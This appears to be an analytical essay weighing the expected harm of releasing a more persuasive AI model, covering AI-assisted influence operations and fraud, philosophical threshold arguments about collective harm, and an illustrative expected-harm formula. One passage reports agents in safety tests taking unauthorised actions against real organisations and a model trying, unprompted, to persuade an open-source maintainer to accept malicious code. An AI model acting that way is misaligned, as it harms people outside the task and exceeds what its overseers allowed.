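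Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website that a Russian-backed operation passed off as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. Then its operators began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a chosen slant.

After the site began using AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even compared with its more active period before the switch. It also covered a wider range of topics, because it could now take mainstream reports and add the slant itself. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else inside the operation changed at the same time.

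The researchers measured what the site published, not how many people read it or changed their minds because of it, so an increase in equally persuasive articles doesn't show that the site gained influence. Most of the articles probably served to make the site look genuine. The operation's notable successes came from more than a dozen invented stories, including one about the Ukrainian president buying luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media.

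The AI-written articles surrounding the yacht story may have helped it spread without persuading anyone themselves, because a website with only one article would look suspicious. The small number of people who read AI-written text can therefore understate its contribution.

Most of the AI-assisted operations that OpenAI has exposed found small audiences. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations scored above 2. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed a fake research institute at the low end of 3. The operation used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute, but typical posts got few views. Of the 36 institute articles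 OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of other people's work.

The Russian campaign in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) spread much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated it Category 5, higher than any operation it had disrupted before. The operators ran a research centre in Latin America through an invented person called Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who they worked for. The operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of the campaign seemed aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

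Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents and to write audio scripts. At least some of their claims reached enough people for fact-checkers to examine them and officials to deny them. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign content.

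A forged document works when people believe it's genuine, which depends more on the letterhead and who passes it along than on the quality of its arguments. A model that is better at debating would probably have added little to this campaign. OpenAI wrote that the two operations in its report "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. It also used AI to generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these attracted few likes, views or replies. The articles had a better chance of finding readers because the outlets that published them already had an audience.

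DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. OpenAI's reports aren't enough to settle this, because they cover only the operations OpenAI caught on its own services.

### Where saturation is plausible

The developer's customers would use its model in different channels, and saturation in one does not imply saturation in the others. An estimate of the release's harm therefore needs a separate judgement for each channel.

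A flat response is most plausible for **mass political posting in major languages**. The Iranian comments were ignored. OpenAI also found in 2025 that "Newstop Africa", the main X account of an AI-assisted operation it calls Stop News, had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets. In June 2026 OpenAI described posts of Chinese origin that attacked American data centres, with no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Another thousand well-written posts from unknown accounts would probably have about as little effect.

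But low engagement with each campaign doesn't prove that the total effect has stopped growing. People tend to believe a claim more when they have seen it before, and propagandists exploit this by posting the same message repeatedly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* points out that AI could make this tactic more effective. If a thousand accounts post the same claim in different words, readers may mistake them for a thousand independent people, so volume could matter even if nobody replies.

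People choose to talk privately to a chatbot or companion app, so the company that runs it already has their attention. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes long-running studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. They became most attached to AI that was moderately relationship-seeking, so turning this behaviour down from its maximum might not protect users. The eight-week experiment suggests that such a company would struggle to change its users' political views with passing hints. It did not test whether a companion could isolate a lonely user or encourage a harmful belief over months of intimate conversation.

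Outsiders can also use private conversation if they can start one. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit on a larger scale. The reports show that these groups see a use for AI, but they don't establish how many additional people the groups recruited through it.

A fraudster can profit even if very few people respond. If one in 10,000 recipients of a million messages loses $2,000, the scheme brings in $200,000. Many scams begin with a message that takes little effort to send, then require weeks of conversation with anyone who replies. A model can conduct thousands of those conversations at once, and a more persuasive model may persuade more victims to continue.

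OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of romance and other scams that used its models. Evidence that scammers use AI is weaker than a count of extra victims would be, and a reliable count would have to exclude people whom a human would have deceived anyway. The argument that fraud is not saturated therefore rests mostly on how scams work. It is still stronger than the same argument about political posts, because fraudsters don't need a mass audience.

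A foreign propagandist can hire many fluent writers of English, but far fewer people can write convincing Icelandic or Kyrgyz. Better translation should therefore make more difference in languages where manipulation used to be scarce. Clumsy language can also expose an operation. One fake research institute referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine had failed to translate the Russian word for a traffic light. AISI mentions that bad actors already use AI to produce content in many languages, but none of these operations provides a comparison of its effects in small and large languages. It therefore remains a reasonable guess that small languages are less saturated with manipulation.

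Autonomous agents could take over some of the distribution work that has limited propagandists so far. These are models that can act over many steps, for example by opening accounts, finding people to contact and following up with them. In cybersecurity tests described in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI says a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Nobody had asked it to manipulate anyone, so this was the model's own behaviour rather than a customer's misuse.

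One incident isn't enough to estimate how often agents would succeed, and the tests ran with some safety filters switched off. But evidence that people ignore mass-produced posts is a poor guide to how someone would respond to an agent that picks them because they have something it needs and writes to them directly.

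## The chance that one release crosses a threshold

Most messages that a persuasive model writes change nothing, and a developer might say the same of its whole release. Several philosophers reply that an act that almost certainly makes no difference can still have a small chance of making a very large one. Their reply depends on thresholds, which are numbers of contributions at which the outcome changes, such as the number of votes needed to win an election. A developer whose release might reach a threshold has to consider the release's expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.

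### Harms too small to notice

In a story from Glover's essay on the no-difference excuse, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they notice that each lunch consists of 100 baked beans, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover's remark that the pleasure of one bean "is below the discrimination threshold", meaning that nobody can notice its loss. The bandits leave pleased, believing they have done no harm, but the villagers go hungry again.

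Glover rejects the bandits' excuse. *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains his reason, which he calls the Principle of Divisibility. When many unnoticeable acts add up to a definite harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm, not as zero. Each bandit took 100 beans in all, so each is responsible for the loss of one lunch, as in the first week.

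However, the beans are a poor model of saturation. A bandit who arrives after the first hundred have emptied the plates isn't responsible for an equal share of the missing beans, because there were none left to take.

Parfit developed the idea with two cases, which McMahan (2021) restates in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*. In one, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that gives a different victim a thousand imperceptible electric shocks at once, which together cause agony. In the other, each torturer's button gives one imperceptible shock to each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as much, but no torturer has perceptibly hurt anyone. Parfit called the second group the Harmless Torturers and held that they act just as wrongly as the first.

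Parfit's preferred explanation was that pain can get worse without the victim noticing, so a torturer who adds a little to a thousand people's pain imposes a large total. (He also offered an explanation based on what the torturers do together.) Propaganda that repeats a claim across many accounts may work similarly, with no single post convincing anyone.

### Kagan's chickens

Kagan argues that in every case of this kind some contributions do make a difference, and that people usually can't tell whether theirs is one of them. His main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. He assumes that the chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it. Buying one would therefore be wrong if it led the farm to raise and kill another, but butchers don't respond to single purchases.

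1. The butcher orders another 25 chickens each time 25 have sold.
2. One purchase therefore changes the day's orders only if the day's total, including that purchase, is an exact multiple of 25.
3. The shopper doesn't know what the total will be. It could be an exact multiple of 25, or anything from one to 24 more than a multiple. With no reason to favour any of these 25 possibilities, the shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.
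4. If the purchase does make a difference, it condemns 25 chickens.
5. The expected cost is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken.

| Chickens sold that day, including the shopper's | Crates ordered | Crates ordered if the shopper had bought none | Extra chickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 74 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 75 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| 76 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

On a day when exactly 75 chickens sell, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any one buyer had stayed away, whether or not that buyer came last.

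If the butcher reorders chickens in batches of T, one purchase has a 1/T chance of triggering an order for T chickens. The expected effect is one chicken whatever the batch size, so the shopper doesn't need to know T.

The argument depends on the assumption in step 3 that the shopper's purchase is equally likely to fall anywhere between two thresholds. If the chance of crossing a threshold were 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 25, the expected harm would fall to a hundredth of a chicken. Kagan accepts that the assumption can fail when the shopper has special information. A shopper who knows for certain that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that other people will buy exactly 66 chickens also knows that buying a 67th will change nothing. The expected harm is then zero, and Kagan concedes that someone who judges acts by their results has no objection to the purchase, leaving aside its influence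 on other shoppers.

In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) discuss the philosopher Julia Nefsky's example of a helpful act with the same structure. Three people want to feed two starving hikers from a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One has a $5 note, another has a $10 note, and the third has only a quarter. The notes total $15, which buys three bars. A fourth would need $16, so adding the quarter would buy nothing, and its owner has little or no reason to put it in.

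### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that people often know enough to reject Kagan's assumption even without exact figures. In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts each month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and he sells the rest to a neighbour as stove fuel. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next.

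The 18,001st sale crosses a threshold and adds 5,000 shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, buying a shirt should lead to about one more shirt on average. But a customer who has seen Richard's sales history knows that the threshold is far above his usual sales. Suppose that sales average 15,000 and follow a bell curve, with about 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance that other people buy exactly 18,000 shirts is then roughly 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives an expected increase of 0.00000006 of a shirt.

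Richard's surplus is a buffer, meaning slack that lets a system absorb small changes. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain buffers at every stage. Supermarkets send unsold meat to dog-food plants, and ranchers cope with bad market conditions by feeding their cattle less. Even small buffers, if reliable, can make a single purchase almost certain to have no effect. Similarly, one more vote is extremely unlikely to decide an election with a clear leader.

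Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds without removing them. When thresholds are further apart, a single act is less likely to cross one, but crossing it may have a correspondingly larger effect. Budolfson doubts that the effects grow enough to compensate. Hedden answers that this overlooks the long term, since slightly lower profits may eventually lead a rancher to leave the business or a newcomer to stay out.

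Hedden's main reply is that real shoppers know much less than Budolfson's customer, who has been told Richard's sales figures and the exact point at which he prints more. Nobody has such figures for the world's chicken trade, and Hedden thinks even industry experts couldn't work out roughly where its thresholds lie. A shopper who knows only that buffers exist has little reason to believe the next threshold is far away.

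Chappell argues in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that buffers are a reason to think a threshold is distant only if other people's behaviour is stable or easy to predict. When a social movement is persuading people to eat less meat, for example, last year's sales are a less reliable guide to this year's.

Both sides can accept the same arithmetic. They disagree about how much an ordinary person knows, which can differ from one system to another. Suppose a bank has staff to check 10,000 suspicious payments a day and usually receives 6,000. The bank can know that a release that adds 200 a day won't overwhelm them. But AI models improve every few months, so last year's volume of fraud is a poor guide to next year's, as Chappell's point would suggest. Even a reliable buffer prevents only a backlog, and doesn't help customers whose payments never looked suspicious.

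Hedden also notes that a purchase can be wrong even if its expected effect is far below one chicken. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners, an expected cost of a hundredth of a chicken is enough. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, express the general condition as an inequality. Written with p for the chance of triggering a harm, H for its size and B for the benefit of acting, the threshold argument condemns the act only if

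p × H > B

Aylsworth and Pham apply the argument to a restaurant that tortures a puppy after every ten orders of an especially delicious chocolate mousse. A customer who orders the mousse has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering the torture, so by this reasoning ordering it is wrong only if the torture outweighs ten times the extra pleasure the mousse gives over a vegan dessert. It surely does. But other cases have smaller chances of triggering harm and larger benefits, and Aylsworth and Pham conclude that the argument can't give one general verdict for all of them.

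For the developer, B is what honest users gain from having the model now instead of in three months. Without B, the threshold argument would rule out far too many releases, because even an update that improves a model's grammar has some tiny chance of helping a fraudster.

### Harm without a sharp step

Nefsky raises a different objection, that there may be no threshold to cross. She considers a village whose anglers each take one fish too many, so that the fish population can no longer replenish itself. Kagan assumes that some particular fish makes the difference, but Nefsky suggests that there may be "no sharp boundary" between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't, just as no single hair separates a bald man from one who isn't bald. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (Chappell, 2013) quotes the passage, which is from 2011.

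Kagan's argument against such cases uses a version of Parfit's torture machine with one victim and a thousand switches, each adding a seemingly imperceptible amount of current. The victim reports no pain when all the switches are off and agony when they are all on. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, the victim would have to give the same answer at every setting. Since the answers differ, at least one switch must change how the victim feels. The change may be so slight that the victim reports mild discomfort eleven times out of a hundred instead of ten.

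Nefsky replies that what people report may not match what they feel. Hedden agrees that this is a weakness, since tissue damage, for example, might change what people report without changing their pain. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) finds that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of this kind, but they don't imply that anyone could perceive the step across it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing the threshold may do no harm that matters morally.

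Chappell answers that "healthy" is a vague word for something that changes by degrees. Each fish removed, or every few fish, leaves the population a little less able to recover, and that loss matters whether or not anyone would still call the population healthy. Nefsky also describes a machine that registers only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. Near the boundary, some disturbance in the room may change the reading, in which case the latest increase didn't cause the change. Chappell replies that, even with that disturbance, the reading would change only once the voltage reached some minimum, so an earlier increase made the difference.

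Hedden argues from the logic of equal pain rather than from what the victim says. If state A is exactly as painful as B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. A thousand steps that each left the pain exactly the same could therefore never lead from comfort to agony, so at least one step must make the pain worse. The victim may be unable to tell which, because a series of states can each be indistinguishable from the next even though the first and last are easy to tell apart. Similarly, two people can look the same height when one is a millimetre taller, but in a long enough line where each person is a millimetre taller than the one before, the last is visibly taller than the first.

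This is a stronger argument than Kagan's, but Hedden identifies an exception. Two outcomes may be so different in kind that neither is better, yet they aren't exactly equal. Suppose each switch makes the pain slightly more intense but also changes it from burning to throbbing or back again. Each step may then be no worse than the one before, even though the last state is far worse than the first. Hedden shows that refusing can still be the better choice for someone who has no idea how many others will flip their switches. With n people, flipping gives a 1/n chance of the worst outcome and no chance of the best, while refusing gives a 1/n chance of the best and no chance of the worst. Each outcome in between has the same probability whether the person flips or refuses.

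The exception may apply to AI releases, because each brings a different mix of benefits and harms. A release might help more people learn a language and more fraudsters impersonate a bank. Hedden's solution is less useful here, because a developer usually has some idea of what its rivals will do. Hedden accepts that the verdict depends on the details when someone has partial knowledge of what others will do.

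In the thesis *The Morality of Collective Harm*, Nefsky answers the wider problem by arguing that an act can help bring about a harm without making a difference to it.

### Past the last threshold

A developer who says "one more release doesn't matter, but ten would" is committing what Chappell calls the chunky fallacy in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021). The harm done by ten releases is the sum of the harm each added when it came out, so if the ten together do harm, at least one of them must have added some.

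But the release that crossed a threshold need not have been the latest one. Kagan's butcher always orders another 25 chickens after selling 25, so the thousandth purchase has the same expected effect as the first. In a saturated system, however, the thresholds get further apart or the harm at each one shrinks, and eventually there may be no thresholds left. The average effect of all the releases so far then overstates the effect of the next one, as it did for the tenth model on the flattening curve.

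According to the argument, a further release does no harm once the last threshold has been passed. Its supporters accept this, as Kagan does for the shopper who knows that 66 other chickens will sell. The developer would need similar knowledge to claim the same result. Suppose it is 90% confident that no thresholds remain. If one more release would add 10,000 fraud victims on average in the other 10% of cases, the expected harm is 1,000 victims. Ignoring that harm would mean rounding a small chance down to zero, which is another of the mistakes on Chappell's list.

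Hedden observes that learning more about where the thresholds lie and how others will act usually lowers an act's expected effect, except in the rare case where the act turns out to be exactly at a threshold. So a developer that believes manipulation is saturated has good reason to investigate, and can't treat its ignorance as evidence of safety.

Replacement raises a further problem, because if one release hadn't crossed a threshold, another might soon have crossed it. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky argues that if one drive pushes emissions over a dangerous level, somebody else's drive would have done so a fraction of a second later. The philosopher John Broome replies that even a tiny delay could change where a storm strikes, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Nefsky answers that the change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse, so it adds nothing to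 the expected harm. The exception is when total emissions peak exactly at a threshold and then fall. No later drive would then have crossed it, so each drive before the peak made a difference.

Chappell accepts a similar limit in *when is inefficacy objectionable* (2020): if other people are certain to bring about a harm whatever one does, there is no point in refusing to take part. The threshold argument therefore gives no reason to refuse when someone else is certain to do all of the same harm, as with George the chemist. In the example, though, the gap before the open-weight model arrives is far longer than the gap between two cars, so crossing a threshold early could still do harm.

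### Where the thresholds for manipulation might be

Fraud has many small thresholds, because each potential victim either sends the money or doesn't. Suppose customers use the developer's model in a million scam conversations, and its extra persuasiveness raises the chance of payment in each by 1 in 50,000. The expected number of extra victims is 20. If the conversations are independent, the chance of no extra victims is about 2 in a billion. A release is therefore more like a million purchases than one, even though any single conversation is unlikely to matter. The expected number would be zero only if the extra persuasiveness didn't affect payment, or if scammers would otherwise have used an equally persuasive model.

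An election has one large threshold, the point at which the other candidate wins. Hedden notes that polls show voters roughly how close they are to it, which makes voting more like Richard's T-shirts than like buying chickens. The campaign in the earlier example won 500 votes, or 550 with a model that changed 10% more minds per conversation. If those 50 extra people switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 100 votes.

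Suppose a million people vote, and the final margin typically differs from the forecast by about 30,000 votes (one standard deviation on a bell curve). If the forecast is a tie, a campaign that gains one candidate 100 votes has about a 1 in 750 chance of deciding the election. If one candidate is forecast to win by ten percentage points, the chance is roughly 260 times smaller, about 1 in 195,000. But a model can be used in many elections at once. If customers ran the same campaign in 75 races of this size that were forecast as ties, the chance of changing at least one result would be nearly 10%.

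Such a change isn't always for the worse. One customer may be helping the better candidate, and two customers on opposite sides may cancel each other out. But the deception itself still harms voters, whoever wins.

A collapse of trust in online evidence is harder to analyse. If trust declines gradually, people may at some point start calling it a collapse without any sudden change having occurred. Chappell's reply to Nefsky would then apply, since each additional wave of convincing fakes does a little harm by making people less willing to believe genuine documents and witnesses. But institutions may react suddenly. A newspaper might stop using readers' videos after being fooled a third time, or a bank might stop accepting customers' recordings as proof of identity.

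These decisions resemble the butcher's call to the supplier, but nobody publishes the thresholds that would trigger them. An institution may not know its own limit until it reaches it, so a developer can't show that the last threshold has already been crossed. Kagan's shopper can assume that the butcher's orders roughly match sales, but we have no similar reason to think that the damage from a loss of trust is proportional to the number of fakes that caused it. A critic therefore can't calculate the expected harm of a release by dividing the total damage by the number of releases.

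### The example release

The developer's case is strongest for mass political posting. Such posts get little attention, which creates a large and fairly reliable buffer between a slightly more persuasive post and any political result. Budolfson's objection therefore applies most strongly here, and the expected harm may be very small, though it could still be substantial if a customer targets a close election.

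The argument that a release may add no harm is much weaker for fraud. In the three months before the open-weight model appears, customers could hold so many conversations that there would almost certainly be some extra victims, unless people have stopped responding to more persuasive scams, and the experiments show no sign of that. Once the open-weight model is out, the expected number of extra victims falls, perhaps to almost zero for fraudsters who would easily switch to it.

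The developer therefore can't claim that its release has no expected harm. To claim that, it would have to know that it was past the last threshold for every way its customers might use the model, and the evidence suggests that it isn't for fraud. This alone doesn't show that the release is wrong, since the expected harm could still be smaller than the benefit to honest users of having the model three months sooner.

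## Estimating the expected harm of one release

To compare the expected harm of releasing now with the benefit to honest users, the developer has to estimate both. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the model below is only an illustration. It can be used to see which assumptions determine the answer, but not to estimate how many people a real release would harm.

For each channel of influence, such as fraud or political posting, the expected marginal harm is

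q × (T × h + L)

- q is the chance that the channel is not saturated, so that a more persuasive model would do more harm there.
- T is the number of months until an equivalent model would arrive anyway.
- h is the extra harm per month if the channel is not saturated.
- L is any lasting harm that the later model would not have caused.

Suppose the developer is 90% sure that fraud is saturated, so q = 0.1. Suppose also that, if fraud is not saturated, the extra persuasiveness would cause 4,000 more successful frauds a month until an equivalent model appears in three months, with no lasting harm. The expected harm is then 0.1 × (3 × 4,000 + 0) = 1,200 frauds. If the developer is instead 99% sure, q falls to 0.01 and the expected harm falls to 120 frauds.

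The same formula gives the earlier estimate of 5,000 extra victims when q = 1 and h is about 1,667. If the channel is half saturated, the developer can halve h.

### How long until a replacement arrives

The three-month delay comes from Raschka's December 2026 estimate for open-weight models, which is based on general benchmarks, not tests of persuasion. Even for general ability, the estimate measures something slightly different from T. It counts the 93 days from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to 3 December. But Kimi's weights had been public since 4 November, so the wait for an open equivalent of Fable 5.1 was only 64 days.

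Other measures give longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* shows that the lag can be longer for a particular skill. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public data, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because companies can tune their models to public tests.

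With h at 4,000 and L at zero, the expected number of extra frauds is as follows.

| Chance that fraud is not saturated (q) | 3 months' delay | 6 months' delay | 9 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |

A developer who is unsure about the delay should use its average length, not its most likely length. If there is an 80% chance of a three-month delay and a 20% chance of a twelve-month delay, the average is 4.8 months. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is then 1,920 frauds, rather than the 1,200 expected from a three-month delay.

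These lags also come only from cases in which a company released the closed model. T should be the wait if the developer holds its model back. That wait could be longer, because open-weight companies may catch up faster when they have a leading product to study. It could also be shorter. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a rival with such a model could release it within weeks.

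### Harm that outlasts the delay

Setting L to zero assumes that the release makes no difference after the equivalent model arrives. This assumption might be wrong for several reasons.

Nobody can recall open weights, but this adds to L only if the later equivalent would have been a closed model, which its owner could withdraw. In the example, the later equivalent is open-weight, so the problem arises only if the developer's own weights leak and the expected open-weight model never appears.

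Lower prices are another source of lasting harm. *Best Practices for Energy Substitution Analysis* (Howard and Sarinsky, 2022) criticises American agencies that assume a new fossil-fuel project merely replaces fuel from elsewhere. The added supply lowers the price, so people use more. For one offshore leasing programme, the responsible agency estimated that without the new drilling, other oil and gas would replace about 80% of the lost production, other energy sources would replace about 10%, and lower consumption would account for the remaining 10%.

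In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected an assumption of complete replacement. The Bureau had approved leases to extend two mines that produced about a fifth of American coal, reasoning that the same amount of coal would otherwise come from elsewhere. It offered no data for this and had itself said that the replacement coal would cost more. In a government forecast that the Bureau relied on for other points, a 52% higher coal price cut consumption by 16%. The court called the assumption "irrational" but left the leases in force while the Bureau redid its analysis.

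The price effect is probably weaker for persuasive AI because fraudsters spend only a small part of their budget on text from a model, whereas coal is a large part of a power station's costs. Any hosting company can also sell access to the open-weight model once it is released, which should lower the price whether or not the developer's model is on sale.

The release may also prompt rivals to launch their next, still more persuasive models sooner. If they launch a month early and those models add 4,000 frauds in that month, then L is 4,000. With q = 0.1, the expected harm rises from 1,200 to 1,600. Rivals might also respond by dropping their fraud checks, which could add victims even if better persuasion adds none. That harm doesn't depend on q, so it belongs outside the brackets, multiplied by its own probability.

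In the example, the most likely source of lasting harm is small-time fraudsters who would never have used the replacement. If they commit 500 extra frauds a month for a year after the replacement arrives, L is 6,000 and the expected harm is 1,800.

### Discounting the benefits too

A rival that would soon have caused the same harm would also have supplied much of the same benefit. Howard and Sarinsky found that agencies often ignore this symmetry. In its analysis of the Willow oil project in Alaska, the Bureau of Land Management subtracted the emissions that other producers would have caused anyway but counted the project's royalties and revenues in full. The agency in charge of offshore leasing did better in 2022 by also subtracting the benefits that substitute energy would have provided.

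The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, describes a similar imbalance in a US Supreme Court ruling about a railway. The agency that approved the railway had counted the economic benefits of the extra oil drilling the line would make possible, but the Court held that the agency didn't have to consider the environmental harm from that drilling.

The benefits and harms of a release should be compared over the same period. Suppose honest users gain $2 million a month from the developer's model, and each fraud costs its victim $2,000. The 1,200 frauds expected over three months would cost victims $2.4 million, while honest users would gain $6 million, or 2.5 times the losses. Comparing three months of losses with the $120 million that honest users would gain over five years would make the benefits look fifty times as large as the losses.

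If L is zero, the delay makes no difference to which side is larger, because T multiplies both. The release does more good than harm if

monthly benefit > q × h × loss per fraud

With these figures, that means $2 million > q × $8 million, so q must be below 0.25. A shorter delay makes the net effect smaller, but it can't turn a harmful release into a beneficial one. A rival's arrival therefore supports the no-difference argument much less than developers might hope.

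If there is lasting harm, a short delay can make the release do more harm than good. With q = 0.1, L = 6,000 and a three-month delay, honest users gain $6 million and fraud victims lose $3.6 million. With a two-week delay, honest users gain only about $1 million, but victims lose about $1.6 million, because most of the harm comes after the replacement has arrived.

The discounts on harm and benefit needn't be equal. Many people who want help with a letter won't run an open-weight model either, so some benefits may last longer than the delay. Kapoor and colleagues list benefits that a closed model can't fully provide, such as letting a hospital adapt a model without sending patients' data to another company. The open-weight replacement would serve those users better, so the developer can't count those benefits in favor of its own release.

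Saturation may reduce benefits too. If people no longer respond to more persuasive scams, they may not respond to more persuasive vaccination campaigns either. A developer can't consistently assume that more persuasive AI would add little fraud and also count large gains for charities and public-health agencies from that persuasiveness. It can still count improvements unrelated to persuasion, such as fewer translation errors.

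### How far to trust the developer's estimate

The developer chooses how to estimate q, and it earns money if q is small enough to justify a release. Experiments show that people act more selfishly when they think someone else would do the harm anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech offered 252 people €10 each to let a mouse be killed. Without the experiment, the laboratory would have killed all the mice, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, knowing that all eight mice would die if even one member took the money. Of these, 58.6% took it, including at least one person in every group, so all the groups' mice were killed.

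Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found a larger effect among traders whose deals cancelled donations for measles vaccines. When any trader could serve the whole market, so that nobody could prevent a deal by staying out, 83% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing, compared with 16% and 32% in two markets where individual traders could prevent some deals. Participants considered the trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so the belief that others would step in changed their behavior more than their moral judgment.

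Bartling and Özdemir are more optimistic. They suggest in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023) that a clear social norm against an act may limit the use of this excuse. An earlier version (2017) reported more firmly that people didn't use the excuse when such a norm existed. This is hard to reconcile with the vaccine experiment, where most participants thought that taking the money was wrong. In any case, the norms about releasing a slightly more persuasive model are much less clear than those about cancelling vaccines.

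None of this shows that people with something to gain underestimate the difference they make. In a version of the mouse experiment that used charitable donations, Falk and colleagues asked uninvolved spectators to predict the results, and the spectators' beliefs were much like those of the people deciding. In the mouse experiment itself, participants tended to overestimate their chance of making a difference, whereas a self-serving error would have been to underestimate it.

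A company, however, has more room for convenient errors. It can choose the benchmark for T and the experiment for q, and stop looking once it likes the answer. Howard and Sarinsky warn that applicants for energy permits have an incentive to choose models that favour their projects. Convenient estimates can also last for years in large organisations. The US Department of the Interior long claimed that offshore drilling would lower total emissions, and gave up the claim only after several courts rejected it.

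Howard and Sarinsky recommend publishing the model and its inputs, and showing how the result changes with the main assumptions. A developer could do the same with q, T, h and L. Outsiders then wouldn't have to trust a precise value of q. With the figures above, they could judge whether q is below 0.25, which is easier than judging whether it is 0.1 or 0.08.

### Whether to count tiny probabilities in full

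Calculations of expected harm count every probability in full, even one that a developer may be tempted to treat as zero, such as a q of 0.01. Sometimes this is clearly right. In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Nye imagines a presidential candidate, Kang, an alien who will enslave and torture all 326 million US citizens if elected and who pays $50 to anyone who votes for him. One vote has about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, but the expected harm of voting for Kang to get the money is still more than five times the harm of enslaving and torturing one person.

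But expected-harm calculations could justify almost anything if someone imagines a large enough disaster. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers a rule that avoids this problem, called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. When people are also very uncertain about everything else that affects the outcome, this rule often favours the option with the higher expected value. But it doesn't require anyone to choose a long shot if its probability is below some threshold, however much is at stake. The paper estimates that this threshold is probably no higher than one in a billion.

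A q of 0.01 is ten million times higher than that. Even the 1 in 195,000 chance of deciding a lopsided election is about 5,000 times higher. So even if the developer accepts that some probabilities are too small to matter, it still has to count a 1% chance of 12,000 frauds.

A separate problem is that the developer may not know the probability precisely. Nye argues that reasoning about expected consequences also works without precise probabilities. If the developer can say only that q lies between 0.01 and 0.1, the release does more good than harm at every value in that range (with L at zero). If the range is 0.1 to 0.6, whether the release does more good than harm depends on the true value, so the developer has a reason to test how people respond before releasing the model.

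### When the sum favours release

A defender of the release can accept everything so far and still justify it under some assumptions. With q = 0.01, a three-month delay and no lasting harm, the expected loss to fraud victims is $240,000, while honest users gain $6 million, 25 times as much. Nye accepts that large enough benefits can justify a risky act, such as speeding through a residential area to get someone to hospital. If the developer is wrong about saturation, the short delay also limits the damage to 12,000 frauds, compared with 48,000 over a full year.

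Lasting effects might even favour the release, making L negative. The developer can watch for fraud and close accounts, which the open-weight company can't do for people who run its model themselves. Some fraudsters might stay with the developer's service after the open-weight model arrives, and the developer might catch them. For L to be negative, the fraud this prevents must outweigh the fraud by people who would never have tried the open-weight model.

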